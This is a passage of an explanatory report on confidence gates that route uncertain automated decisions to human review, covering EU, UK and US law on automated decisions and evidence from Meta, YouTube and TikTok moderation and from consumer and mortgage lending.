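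Red flags may still help in other settings despite that result. The early warning score is simple and well tested, whereas a stakes rule helps most where the score is new or omits something important. But an operator can count the extra reviews a rule causes and the extra errors it catches, and should drop a rule that adds many reviews but catches few errors.

### European law on decisions without a person

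The law imposes some stakes rules, so operators cannot drop them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects for a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that the article is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

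The article has three exceptions. An operator may decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the operator must at least let the person obtain human intervention, explain their side and contest the decision.

Sending only uncertain cases to human review does not avoid the prohibition. Suppose a lender's model refuses 60 applicants outright and sends 140 to underwriters. A person decides the 140 cases, provided that the underwriters really weigh them. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, cites guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities that rule out "a token review". The other 60 applicants have still had a solely automated decision. The lender must either bring those refusals under an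 exception and offer human review to anyone who asks, or stop refusing applicants automatically.

The contract exception applies only if the automation is *necessary*. Under the authorities' guidelines, automation is not necessary if the operator has another effective and less intrusive way to reach the decision. A lender with a review band already employs people who decide applications, so it will have to argue that they could not handle the rest. The volume of applications may be a good enough argument.

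In 2025 the European Commission proposed to settle this point in operators' favour by applying the exception even where a person could have taken the decision. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, says an early compromise draft in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, appeared to remove the changes to Article 22. The governments agreed on their position in October 2026 and now enter negotiations over the final law (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The existing article applies until those negotiations finish.

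The rules are stricter for hospitals, where an automated decision based on health data needs suitable safeguards and either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. An unconscious patient cannot consent, so without such a law, a triage gate that automatically sends patients to the ordinary queue is hard to justify if the wait could affect them significantly. The simplest remedy is for a nurse to decide.

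The Uber case tested the idea of acting first and reviewing later. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000, after a French human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the CNIL, the French authority that worked on the case, lists the decisions at issue: temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary or permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human had taken part in these decisions and that they significantly affected drivers, who could not earn while locked out. Uber is appealing. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

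If the decision stands, an action will not fall outside Article 22 just because it can be reversed. An operator may still freeze an account first under one of the exceptions, for example where national law authorises the freeze to combat fraud. It is less clear how long a suspension must last to count as significant, though a week without work is more likely to qualify than an hour's freeze on a rarely used account.

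### When the score is itself the decision

Lenders often buy their scores from a credit bureau, and the bureau can argue that it decides nothing. In *OQ v Land Hessen*, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. When she asked how her score worked, SCHUFA explained its methods in broad terms but would not disclose the factors or their weights, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

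The CJEU disagreed. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score was poor. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it in this way. Otherwise there would be a gap in the law, because the bureau would owe the applicant no explanation for a decision it had not made, and the bank could not give one because it generally didn't know how the score worked.

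An employee who signs off whatever the score implies therefore does not take the bureau outside Article 22. A wide review band might, if underwriters regularly lend to people with poor scores and refuse people with good ones, because the score then no longer determines the outcome. But the court did not say how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing on it strongly. A bureau also sells the same score to many lenders and doesn't set their thresholds, so whether Article 22 covers its scoring may depend on gates it has never seen.

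A later case dealt with what an applicant can find out. The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes how an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information showing that her credit standing was very good.

In that case, C-203/22, the CJEU ruled that a person in this position has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. It might be enough to tell the applicant how far different personal data would have changed the result. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, since most people could understand neither. A company that claims a trade secret must show the protected information to the authority or court, which then decides how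 much the applicant can see.

This duty applies to the automated decisions, which are the high-confidence ones, so reviewing the uncertain cases does nothing to meet it. A useful explanation of an automated refusal would probably have to cover both the score and the threshold. For example, an applicant with an estimated default probability of 0.31 might learn that paying off one credit card would have lowered it below 0.28, where refusals begin.

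### The British version

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has now loosened its rules on automated decisions. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have generally allowed significant automated decisions, and the old restrictions remain mainly for sensitive data such as health records. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the regulator as describing the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". The operator must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it.

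These duties apply when a decision has "no meaningful human involvement". Draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), explains what counts as meaningful involvement in automated decision-making (ADM). The reviewer should assess the decision, take the relevant data into account, understand the system's limits, and have the authority to change the outcome. This has to happen before each decision takes effect, so spot checks are not sufficient.

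Under this test, decisions in the review band can count as human if the reviewers have real discretion, and all others are automated. Choosing the thresholds does not count as human involvement, since the ICO excludes people who merely design or build a system. A lender in Britain may use a confidence gate without finding an exception first, as long as everyone it refuses automatically can challenge the result. A hospital must still meet one of the special conditions for health data.

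Simple rules based on stakes may fall outside these provisions. The guidance gives the example of a business that decides in advance which payment cards it will accept, so the software only applies a person's choice. A fixed rule that no loan above £200,000 gets automatic approval looks similar, but a threshold on a credit score does not, because the score evaluates the applicant.

The guidance is not final. Arnold & Porter expects a later statutory code to carry more weight because courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases (*The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*, 2026). The Information Commission took over this work when it replaced the ICO on 30 September 2026. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

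### Complaints about moderation

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform may remove a post automatically, but it must let the user complain. Article 20(6), which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, requires platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of" suitably qualified people, and not entirely by software.

A platform may therefore send only uncertain posts to human review when deciding on the original removal, but it may not reject complaints whenever the model is confident. The work this rule adds depends on how many people complain, which is usually far fewer than the number who lose a post. The rule doesn't help with posts the model wrongly left up unless someone reports the post and then complains when the platform refuses to remove it.

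"Under the supervision of" could mean that a qualified person approves each answer, or that staff oversee a process in which software drafts most of them. The second arrangement would save a great deal of time but comes close to what the end of the sentence prohibits. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a European Parliament question, asks the Commission how it checks and enforces the rule.

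Article 22 of the GDPR can also apply to moderation, though most content removals probably don't have a significant enough effect. Closing the account of someone who earns a living on the platform is much closer to what happened to Uber's drivers.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the system more than the individual decision. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-trust it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Annex III's list of high-risk uses includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness, prioritising emergency calls and triaging emergency patients, but not moderating posts.

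A gate can satisfy Article 14 without a person reading every case. The article requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify individuals from biometric data, such as faces. For other systems, the amount of oversight has to suit the risks and the context. A bank could plausibly comply by having a review band, staff who monitor the automatic decisions, and a working way to suspend those decisions. Each refusal would still have to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR.

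None of these duties applies yet, because an amending regulation postponed them. That regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, as Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains. Triage software may also be a medical device, so its maker will have to work out which date applies.

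### Reasons instead of reviewers in the United States

US credit law gives applicants a right to reasons for a refusal but does not require a human decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must generally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving the complete application. The notice must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Stating that the applicant failed to achieve a qualifying score is not enough. A gate with no human reviewers could comply if the lender can work out which factors lowered each score. California goes further in its rules on automated decision-making, which start to apply on 1 January 2027.

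The official commentary on Regulation B covers the review band, which it calls a "gray band". If a lender refuses an application on its score alone, the reasons it gives must come from the factors that the system scored. If the application passed scoring and an underwriter then refused it, the reasons must come from what the underwriter considered. If the score fell in the gray band and an underwriter refused the application, the reasons must come from both. A lender with a gate therefore has to record the route each application took, and its underwriters have to write down why they refused an application.

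## How well do gates work in content moderation?

Meta removed millions of posts a day from Facebook and Instagram in December 2024, and it estimates that one or two in every ten of those removals were mistakes. The estimate, from Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), excludes large spam attacks. Meta has since raised its thresholds, begun publishing its precision and replaced much of its human review with language models. Few operators of confidence gates have disclosed as much, though nearly all of the figures come from Meta itself.

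### From upload to appeal

Software first compares a new post with digital fingerprints of material that Meta has already judged, as it did with copies of the Christchurch video. A match can trigger immediate removal. Classifiers then score the post, each estimating the probability that it breaks a particular policy, so the same photograph can score high for nudity and low for hate speech.

If a post's score passes the removal threshold, the software deletes it. At a slightly lower score, the software may demote the post so fewer people see it in their feeds. Demotion is a milder form of hiding a post until review, so it restricts harmless posts less but also gives users less protection from harmful ones. In January 2025, Meta said it was ending most demotions of posts that its software only suspected of breaking its rules, and would require more confidence for the rest.

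Doubtful posts join a review queue, along with posts that users have reported. Since 2020 Meta has ordered this queue by how severe the suspected violation is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. Suppose one post has a 0.90 probability of being harmful and will reach 100 people, while another has a probability of 0.30 and will reach 100,000. Reviewing the first prevents 90 harmful views on average, and reviewing the second prevents 30,000. Moderators should therefore review the second post before the first, although the first is much more likely to be harmful.

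Early in 2025, Meta added another gate inside the queue. A language model removes posts from the queue when it is highly confident that they are harmless, which leaves moderators more time for the rest. Users can usually appeal when Meta takes down their posts, and a small number of these cases go on to the Oversight Board.

### Higher thresholds at Meta

On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would tune its filters to require much higher confidence before removing anything. He said in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (2025) that this would mean fewer wrongful removals, but also that "we're going to catch less bad stuff." He also announced the stakes rule mentioned earlier, under which Meta scans for illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation, and generally acts on other violations only after a user reports them.

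Over the next three months Meta raised its automated thresholds, switched off systems that its audits found were making too many mistakes, and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal. It reported that mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March. By August the reduction was more than 75% on a weekly basis, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

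Those reductions are in the *number* of mistakes, which a platform can halve by removing half as many posts, without becoming more accurate. Meta did remove less content in a range of policy areas. Suppose that 15% of removals were mistakes at the start and 10% at the end, which roughly fits the company's worldwide figures. For the number of mistakes to fall by 75%, total removals would have to fall by more than 60%. On those assumptions, most of the reduction in mistakes came from removing less content.

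Meta first published its precision for the third quarter of 2025, when it was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By mid-2026 it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The 2025 report also gives the share of all posts that Meta wrongly removed, which was less than 0.1%. This figure is more flattering, but it would be small even if the gate were poor, because most posts are never near a threshold.

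The table also lists the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook. Meta defines prevalence as the share of *views* that go to violating posts, and estimates it from samples. Since people can only view what the gate has let through, prevalence is a rough measure of missed cases, weighted by views.

| Period | What Meta reported about mistakes | Views of violent and graphic content, Facebook |
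|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 1 to 2 in 10 removals wrong (December) | 0.06–0.07% |
| Q1 2025 | US mistakes down by half | about 0.09% |
| Q2 2025 | US mistakes down by over 75% | higher (no figure) |
| Q3 2025 | Precision over 90% on Facebook, over 87% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% |
| Q4 2025 | Same rate, except during a bug | 0.15–0.16% |
| Q2 2026 | Precision about 91% on Facebook, 92% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% |

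In each of these reports, Meta described prevalence as largely unchanged for most kinds of violation. But the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook roughly tripled in eighteen months. Meta's explanations varied. It attributed the rise in early 2025 partly to more people sharing such material and partly to its work on reducing mistakes, and the next rise to that work alone. Then it retrained its reviewers, which changed how they labelled the samples, and in 2026 it cited real-world events. The higher thresholds let more violent content through, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the published figures do not separate that effect from the others. Even after the increase, such content accounts for about one in 500 views.

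A software bug caused the exception in late 2025. It raised false positives, or false alarms, by over 100% for "a very brief period", according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). In the previous quarter, Meta had counted 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, as Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. Together that is about 570,000 a day, so each day of the bug could have added more than half a million. A faulty classifier can repeat the same mistake on every post it scores, so it can add far more errors than a tired moderator would in a shift.

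### What goes into the 91%

Meta measures precision by having people label a sample of removed posts as violating or not. Sometimes two people label the same post, and a third settles any disagreement. Meta's *Precision* (2025), which explains the method, says the measurement covers most enforcement actions and the company is still extending it to the rest.

The sample pools removals by software with removals by moderators, so a fall in precision could come from a badly set threshold or from careless reviewers, with no way to tell which. It also averages easy removals with hard ones. Suppose overall precision is 91%, half of the removed items were copies of known material, and 99.9% of those were removed correctly. Only 82% of the other removals would then be correct. An operator choosing a threshold needs to know the precision of removals just above it, which will usually be lower still.

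In the same month that it changed its thresholds, Meta also dropped a number of restrictions on what people could say about immigration and gender. SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Lebanon, argues that the first-quarter figures probably do not reflect what is happening on the platforms, because the rule changes affect how Meta assesses and reports violations such as hate speech. An insult that broke the rules in December but was allowed in February no longer counts as a missed case, even if just as many people see it. Precision could also rise, because hateful speech is hard to judge and a platform that stops removing borderline examples has fewer hard decisions to get wrong.

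### The Oversight Board's cases

The Oversight Board can examine how a single post moved through the pipeline. In 2020 Instagram's software removed a Brazilian user's pictures for a breast cancer campaign because they showed nipples, although Meta's rules allowed nudity for that purpose. The software had failed to recognise the words "breast cancer" on the image in Portuguese. The Board called for better detection of text on images and regular audits of a random sample of automated removals. Meta later improved the detection, and in one month of 2023 this sent about 2,500 posts to human reviewers that the software would previously have removed. This is a useful kind of stakes rule because a simple clue about context can send a post to human review even when the confidence score is high.

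Another error began when a human reviewer added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a matching bank, and the software then removed the cartoon wherever it appeared. Of 215 users who appealed, 98% won, but each successful appeal restored only one copy. The cartoon stayed in the bank until the case reached the Board, which ruled on it in 2022, so the software kept removing it when other people posted it.

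In the third case, Meta moved its thresholds the other way. After the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, it lowered the confidence it required for removing several kinds of content. The Wall Street Journal reported that the confidence required to hide hostile comments fell from 80% to 40% across much of the Middle East, and later to 25% in the Palestinian territories. In November, Instagram's software removed a video of the aftermath of a strike near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. Software also rejected the user's appeal, because the classifier had given the video a high confidence score for breaking the rules. The Board decided that the video should be on the platform behind a warning screen. It also found that Meta had not restored its earlier thresholds by 11 December.

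Platforms discover mistakes made with high confidence mainly through appeals. If the score that caused a removal also decides the appeal, the platform turns away the people who could report those mistakes, which defeats the purpose of appealing. The EU rule against deciding complaints solely by software is meant to prevent this.

### Two platforms without their reviewers

In March 2020 the pandemic sent most content reviewers home, where many of them could not do the work. YouTube let its software remove videos that a person would normally have checked first, and said it preferred removing too much to removing too little. To partly compensate, it generally gave no strike (a penalty that counts towards closing a channel) for a video that nobody had reviewed, unless the software was highly confident.

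| YouTube | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

The share of removed videos that YouTube reinstated rose from 0.7% to 1.4%. Many people who lose a video never appeal, so these percentages understate the false alarms in both periods, but the doubling is hard to explain unless removals became less accurate. YouTube began bringing reviewers back in September.

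This is far from a clean experiment, because YouTube lowered its standard for removal in sensitive areas at the same time as it lost reviewers. Removals for suspected violent extremism or danger to children more than tripled. The lower standard agrees with the cost formulas, which give a low cut-off for an operator without reviewers when a missed case is very serious. False alarms therefore rose both because reviewers were missing and because YouTube deliberately chose to accept more of them.

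Facebook (now Meta) had the opposite result in some areas. With fewer reviewers, it took action on 275,000 Instagram posts about suicide and self-injury in the second quarter of 2020, down from 1.3 million in the first. Nothing suggests that people posted that much less of this material. The company had relied on reviewers to find and confirm it, so most of the posts probably stayed up. Removing the review tier can increase either kind of error, depending on what the software does with cases that no one is available to review.

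### Language models replace reviewers

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would spend the next few years moving enforcement to more advanced AI systems, deploying each one once it had consistently outperformed existing methods. The company would also rely less on outside contractors, which had supplied many of its moderators. Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of these contractors. In early tests, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. According to the announcement, they work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the earlier systems covered about 80 languages.

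At Meta, language models had already taken over about half of all requests for human review when the Financial Times reported on the change, and the company planned to raise that to nine in ten for some types of content by the end of 2026. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) summarises the report and adds that Meta trained the models partly on moderators' past decisions in appeals. People still make some decisions regardless of the model's confidence, and Meta gives the examples of appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

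By Meta's account, the models make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average when enforcing the rules, and find 10% more violations. Suppose moderators remove 100 posts, 90 of them rightly. If both percentages describe counts over the same material, a model would make 99 correct removals and 8.7 mistaken ones, and precision would rise from 90% to about 92%. That is a modest improvement in accuracy. The extra violations found matter more, and so does the cost, since the Financial Times put the savings at billions of dollars a year. (Meta denies that saving money is the purpose.)

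Employees have given a much more critical account. One told the Financial Times that the models still remove or hide harmless posts and that there is too little oversight for such a rapid rollout, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Others complained that Meta lacked adequate measures of performance, a claim the company rejects. In November, staff told the Guardian that the systems handled nuance poorly, particularly outside English, and that some moderation teams had shrunk to half their former size. One called the situation "really a mess", according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. The same employees said that wrongly treated users now found it harder to reach anyone who could help.

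Both accounts could be true. If a language accounts for 2% of removals and precision in that language falls from 90% to 60%, overall precision falls by only 0.6 of a point. No one would notice that in a figure Meta rounds to "around 91%", but the people who work on that language would see errors constantly. On the other hand, employees whose teams are shrinking hear about failures all day and have no reason to hear about the posts that a model judged correctly. Overall precision did not fall while the models were taking over, which is evidence against their failing everywhere.

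There is little evidence from outside the platforms. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the previous rate, according to bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). But the group can only count the takedowns it learns of, and some of the increase may be due to the group becoming better known.

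Meta's measurements are also becoming harder to interpret. The company credits language models with reducing nudity and sexual activity from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook between late 2025 and mid-2026. It had said in March that its next reports would use AI tools to help measure prevalence. If the enforcement and measurement models misclassify the same kinds of post, those posts will be neither removed nor counted as missed. Human labels on a random sample would show whether the fall is real. The laboratory tests of language models as moderators described later give some idea of how likely such shared errors are.

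### Error rates reported in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to report indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. Until recently, each platform used its own format. The first reports in a common template were due in February 2026 and cover the second half of 2025 (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation*, 2026).

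TikTok relies on automation more openly than most platforms. In that half-year it removed about 112 million items in the EU, and software acted on 93.8% of violating content before any human review. TikTok later confirmed 97.6% of the automated decisions as accurate, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. The remaining 2.4% comes to about 2.5 million wrongful removals, or nearly 14,000 a day.

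In the first half of 2026, TikTok's automated share rose to 94.1%, and it had 3,738 moderators covering the EU, 41% fewer than in October 2024. Drecksler (2026) notes in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* that TikTok had added 64 moderators since the previous report, so most of the cut came earlier.

It is hard to tell whether accuracy suffered. TikTok reported that its automated moderation was 99.1% accurate in the second half of 2024 (Social Media Today), which would mean that the error rate has since risen from 0.9% to 2.4%. But the later figures include comments, which TikTok's earlier DSA reports left out, and TikTok may also have changed how it measures accuracy. It originally used the outcomes of users' appeals (TikTok, 2023), a method that counts every wrongful removal as correct if nobody contests it.

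*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the new figures from the eight largest social media platforms, five of which are in the table. Recall is the share of violating cases that the software caught, so one minus recall is the share it missed. The last column shows how common violations were in the cases each platform measured, calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall in the other three columns.

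| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of measured cases that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | about 1% or less |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | under 2% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | 1% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 96% |

Facebook's software missed almost half of the violations, yet its accuracy rounds to 100% because nearly all the content it checked was harmless. YouTube's software caught about one violation in 700. Software that removed nothing would have matched YouTube's accuracy of 98.9%.

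TikTok's figures seem to describe a list of removals rather than its uploads as a whole. About 964 of every 1,000 cases behind them broke the rules, yet TikTok removes only about 0.5% of the videos that people upload worldwide. Of those 1,000 cases, the software removed 904 violations and left 60 to others, wrongly removed 22 harmless items, and correctly left 14 alone. The recall of 93.8% also equals the share of violating content that software handled on its own, so TikTok seems to count as "missed" only the violations that it later found by another route. If so, a harmful video that no one ever noticed does not affect the figure.

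Snapchat reported an accuracy of 0.84, but its precision of 0.94 and recall of 0.95 would require an accuracy of at least 0.88, even allowing for rounding. It may have averaged results from different countries. The differences between platforms in each of these columns mostly reflect how they count.

Trujillo and colleagues found further problems when they compared the reports with the DSA Transparency Database, where platforms must file a record of every moderation decision. TikTok reported about 259 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms, but the database held 169 million. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their database records as fully automated. X labelled almost all of its decisions as manual, although it made practically all of them on the day the content appeared. The law also requires accuracy figures for each official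 EU language, and only Facebook and Instagram supplied all 24. Those two platforms' figures could help to test the employees' complaint about languages other than English once they cover the period after the language models were introduced.

The database records whether software detected a post and whether software made the decision, but not the score or the threshold, which is a more basic limit for anyone studying gates. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.58 billion records from the months around the European Parliament elections of June 2024 and found no meaningful change in the volume or speed of moderation. The platforms may have left their settings alone or adjusted them in ways the database does not capture.

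### Decisions that users overturned

Users in the EU appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems in the first two years of the DSA. The platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The 30% is not an error rate for moderation as a whole, because people appeal the decisions they believe are wrong. The reversals put right a lot of harm, but they also show that platforms often change a decision when they review it again.

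TikTok's worldwide numbers allow a rough check on its claims. According to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, TikTok removed 175.3 million videos in the last quarter of 2025, 152.6 million of them by automation, and reinstated 8.4 million after further review. If 2.4% of the automated removals were wrong, as in the EU, they account for at most 3.7 million reinstatements. The other 4.7 million would have to come from the 22.7 million removals that involved people, which would mean about 21% of those were wrong. Otherwise, the software must be less accurate on videos worldwide than on all content in the EU. The 21% error rate is plausible if people mainly get the hard cases.

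Users who lose an internal appeal can go to an independent dispute body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, reported a share of over three quarters for its first ten months. According to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*, that includes cases the user won by default because the platform never sent the content. *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (Glismann, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the centre had found platforms' decisions wrong in more than 1,700 cases, and that some of the complaints were about posts that platforms had wrongly left up.

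These numbers are tiny compared with the 165 million internal appeals, and how easily users can complain affects all of them. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (EU Reporter, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). A platform with a confusing appeal form will reverse fewer decisions, so it will appear to make fewer mistakes if mistakes are measured by reversals.

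## How well do gates work in lending?

Moderators can usually tell whether a post breaks the rules by reading it, but an underwriter cannot tell from a loan application whether the borrower will default. The default may be two years away and may follow from an unexpected redundancy. Both the model and the underwriter are forecasting, so the perfect reviewer in the earlier formulas cannot exist in lending. A review is worth paying for only if the underwriter can find useful information that the model does not have. Randomised experiments at real companies have tested how often that happens.

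An application usually has to pass policy rules before its score matters. For example, a lender may reject anyone who is under 18 or currently bankrupt. The model then estimates the probability that the applicant will default within a set period. In lending, the lower threshold is the approval line, the upper threshold is the decline line, and the review band between them is the referral band. Staff can sometimes overrule the score outside this band too. A low-side override approves someone whose score was too poor, and a high-side override refuses someone whose score was good enough.

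### Two applicants at 8%

A default probability is a forecast about the borrower, not a measure of how reliable that forecast is. Suppose two applicants both have an estimate of 8%. The first has a long credit history and resembles 5,000 past borrowers, 400 of whom defaulted. The second arrived in the country last year and resembles only 25 past borrowers, two of whom defaulted. Allowing for chance, the true default rate is probably between 7% and 9% among people like the first applicant, but it could be anywhere from 1% to 26% among people like the second.

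Credit models' estimates also rest on more data for some applicants than for others, although the models do not literally count lookalikes. A gate that uses only the estimate treats both people the same. Each has a confidence score of 0.92 for the decision to lend, even though one more document could change the second estimate a great deal and would hardly affect the first.

Lenders also refuse people without being confident that they will default. If a lender refuses applicants whose predicted probability of default is above 0.12, about 88 of every 100 applicants just over that cutoff would have repaid. A content platform whose removals were wrong that often would have very low precision. The lender may still be right to refuse, because one default can cancel the profit from ten sound loans. It cannot easily check whether its refusals were right, because it never sees whether those applicants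 would have repaid.

### Where a review pays for itself

The lender in the earlier table earns £600 on a £10,000 loan if the borrower repays and loses £6,000 if the borrower defaults. A review costs £60. The best single cut-off for a lender without underwriters was about 0.091.

The fallible underwriter in that table caught 80% of bad loans, which is an optimistic rate for predicting defaults. Suppose instead that she flags 40% of the applicants who would default and 10% of those who would repay, and that the lender refuses everyone she flags. The table below gives the average profit per application for each route.

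| Estimated default probability | Approve | Refuse | Review first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | £468 | £0 | £397 |
| 0.08 | £72 | £0 | £149 |
| 0.10 | −£60 | £0 | £66 |
| 0.15 | −£390 | £0 | −£141 |

Human review is the best option for loan applications with a predicted default risk between about 0.05 and 0.12. Below that range, there are too few bad loans to find. Above it, the loans the reviewer approves earn too little to cover the cost of reviewing all the applications. A review is worth most at the profit-maximising cut-off of 0.091, where it gains £104 after its own cost.

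Of the two applicants at 8%, the one with the long history gives the underwriter mostly information the model has already used. If she can catch only 15% of the defaulters among such people, while still flagging 10% of the sound borrowers, a review lowers the average profit from £72 to £29. The lender should approve this applicant automatically. For the newcomer, she might learn much more from a payslip or a foreign credit report. If she can catch 40% of the defaulters in that group, a review raises the average profit to £149. The two applicants should take different routes, so the gate needs a second number, such as a measure of how much data is behind each estimate.

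### Desktop Underwriter

US mortgage lenders have used gates of this kind for three decades. Freddie Mac, one of the two large government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, launched a statistical system called Loan Prospector in 1995. The other, Fannie Mae, soon followed with Desktop Underwriter. By 2002, about two thirds of home mortgages went through one of these two systems or a lender's own, according to Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006). Under the older manual process, a single major weakness often ruled an applicant out. A statistical model can instead weigh that weakness against the applicant's strengths.

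Desktop Underwriter assesses the risk of serious delinquency (long-overdue payments). It recommends "Approve" if the risk is acceptable and "Refer with Caution" if it is not. Fannie Mae's *B3-2-07, Refer with Caution Recommendations* (2023) attributes "Refer with Caution" to the combined number and severity of an application's risk factors. The software applies policy rules separately, so a loan with acceptable risk can receive "Approve/Ineligible" if it breaks a product requirement, according to Fannie Mae's *B3-2-06, Approve/Ineligible Recommendations* (2023).

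After a "Refer with Caution" result, the lender can correct any wrong data and resubmit the application. Otherwise it can no longer sell the loan to Fannie Mae based on the software's approval, and can either underwrite the loan manually, under different rules, or refuse it. Like the Federal Housing Administration's TOTAL scorecard, this gate does not decline applications automatically, but it does not guarantee a review. Manual underwriting takes longer and needs more documents. If the lender refuses the loan to avoid the extra work, the referral has the same effect on the borrower as an automatic refusal.

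In 2002, Gates, Perry and Zorn concluded in *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending* that Freddie Mac's system predicted defaults better than traditional processing and discriminated less, as Inside Mortgage Finance reported at the time. Gates and Zorn were assessing their employer's product, and both the software and the rules have changed since then. But later randomised experiments at other companies also found that software did better than people working alone.

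### Upstart's 91%

Upstart, an American company that arranges consumer loans for banks and credit unions, reported that 91% of its loans in the third quarter of 2025 needed no human intervention by the company, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*. Its lending rose by 50% in the second quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Loan Originations Jump 50% as It Preps Bank Launch* (2026), and reached $4.12 billion in the third, according to FinancialContent's *Upstart (NASDAQ:UPST) posts better-than-expected sales in Q3 2026, stock soars* (2026).

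The 91% is a share of loans made, whereas the system's coverage would be a share of all applications. Upstart made 428,056 loans in the third quarter of 2025, and 20.6% of requests for a rate ended in a loan. That implies about 2.1 million requests, of which about 1.65 million led to no loan. Some of those people were refused and others turned down the offer. The published share can't be used to work out how many of the refusals were automatic. "Human intervention" may also include checking a document, so the other 9% were not necessarily difficult credit decisions.

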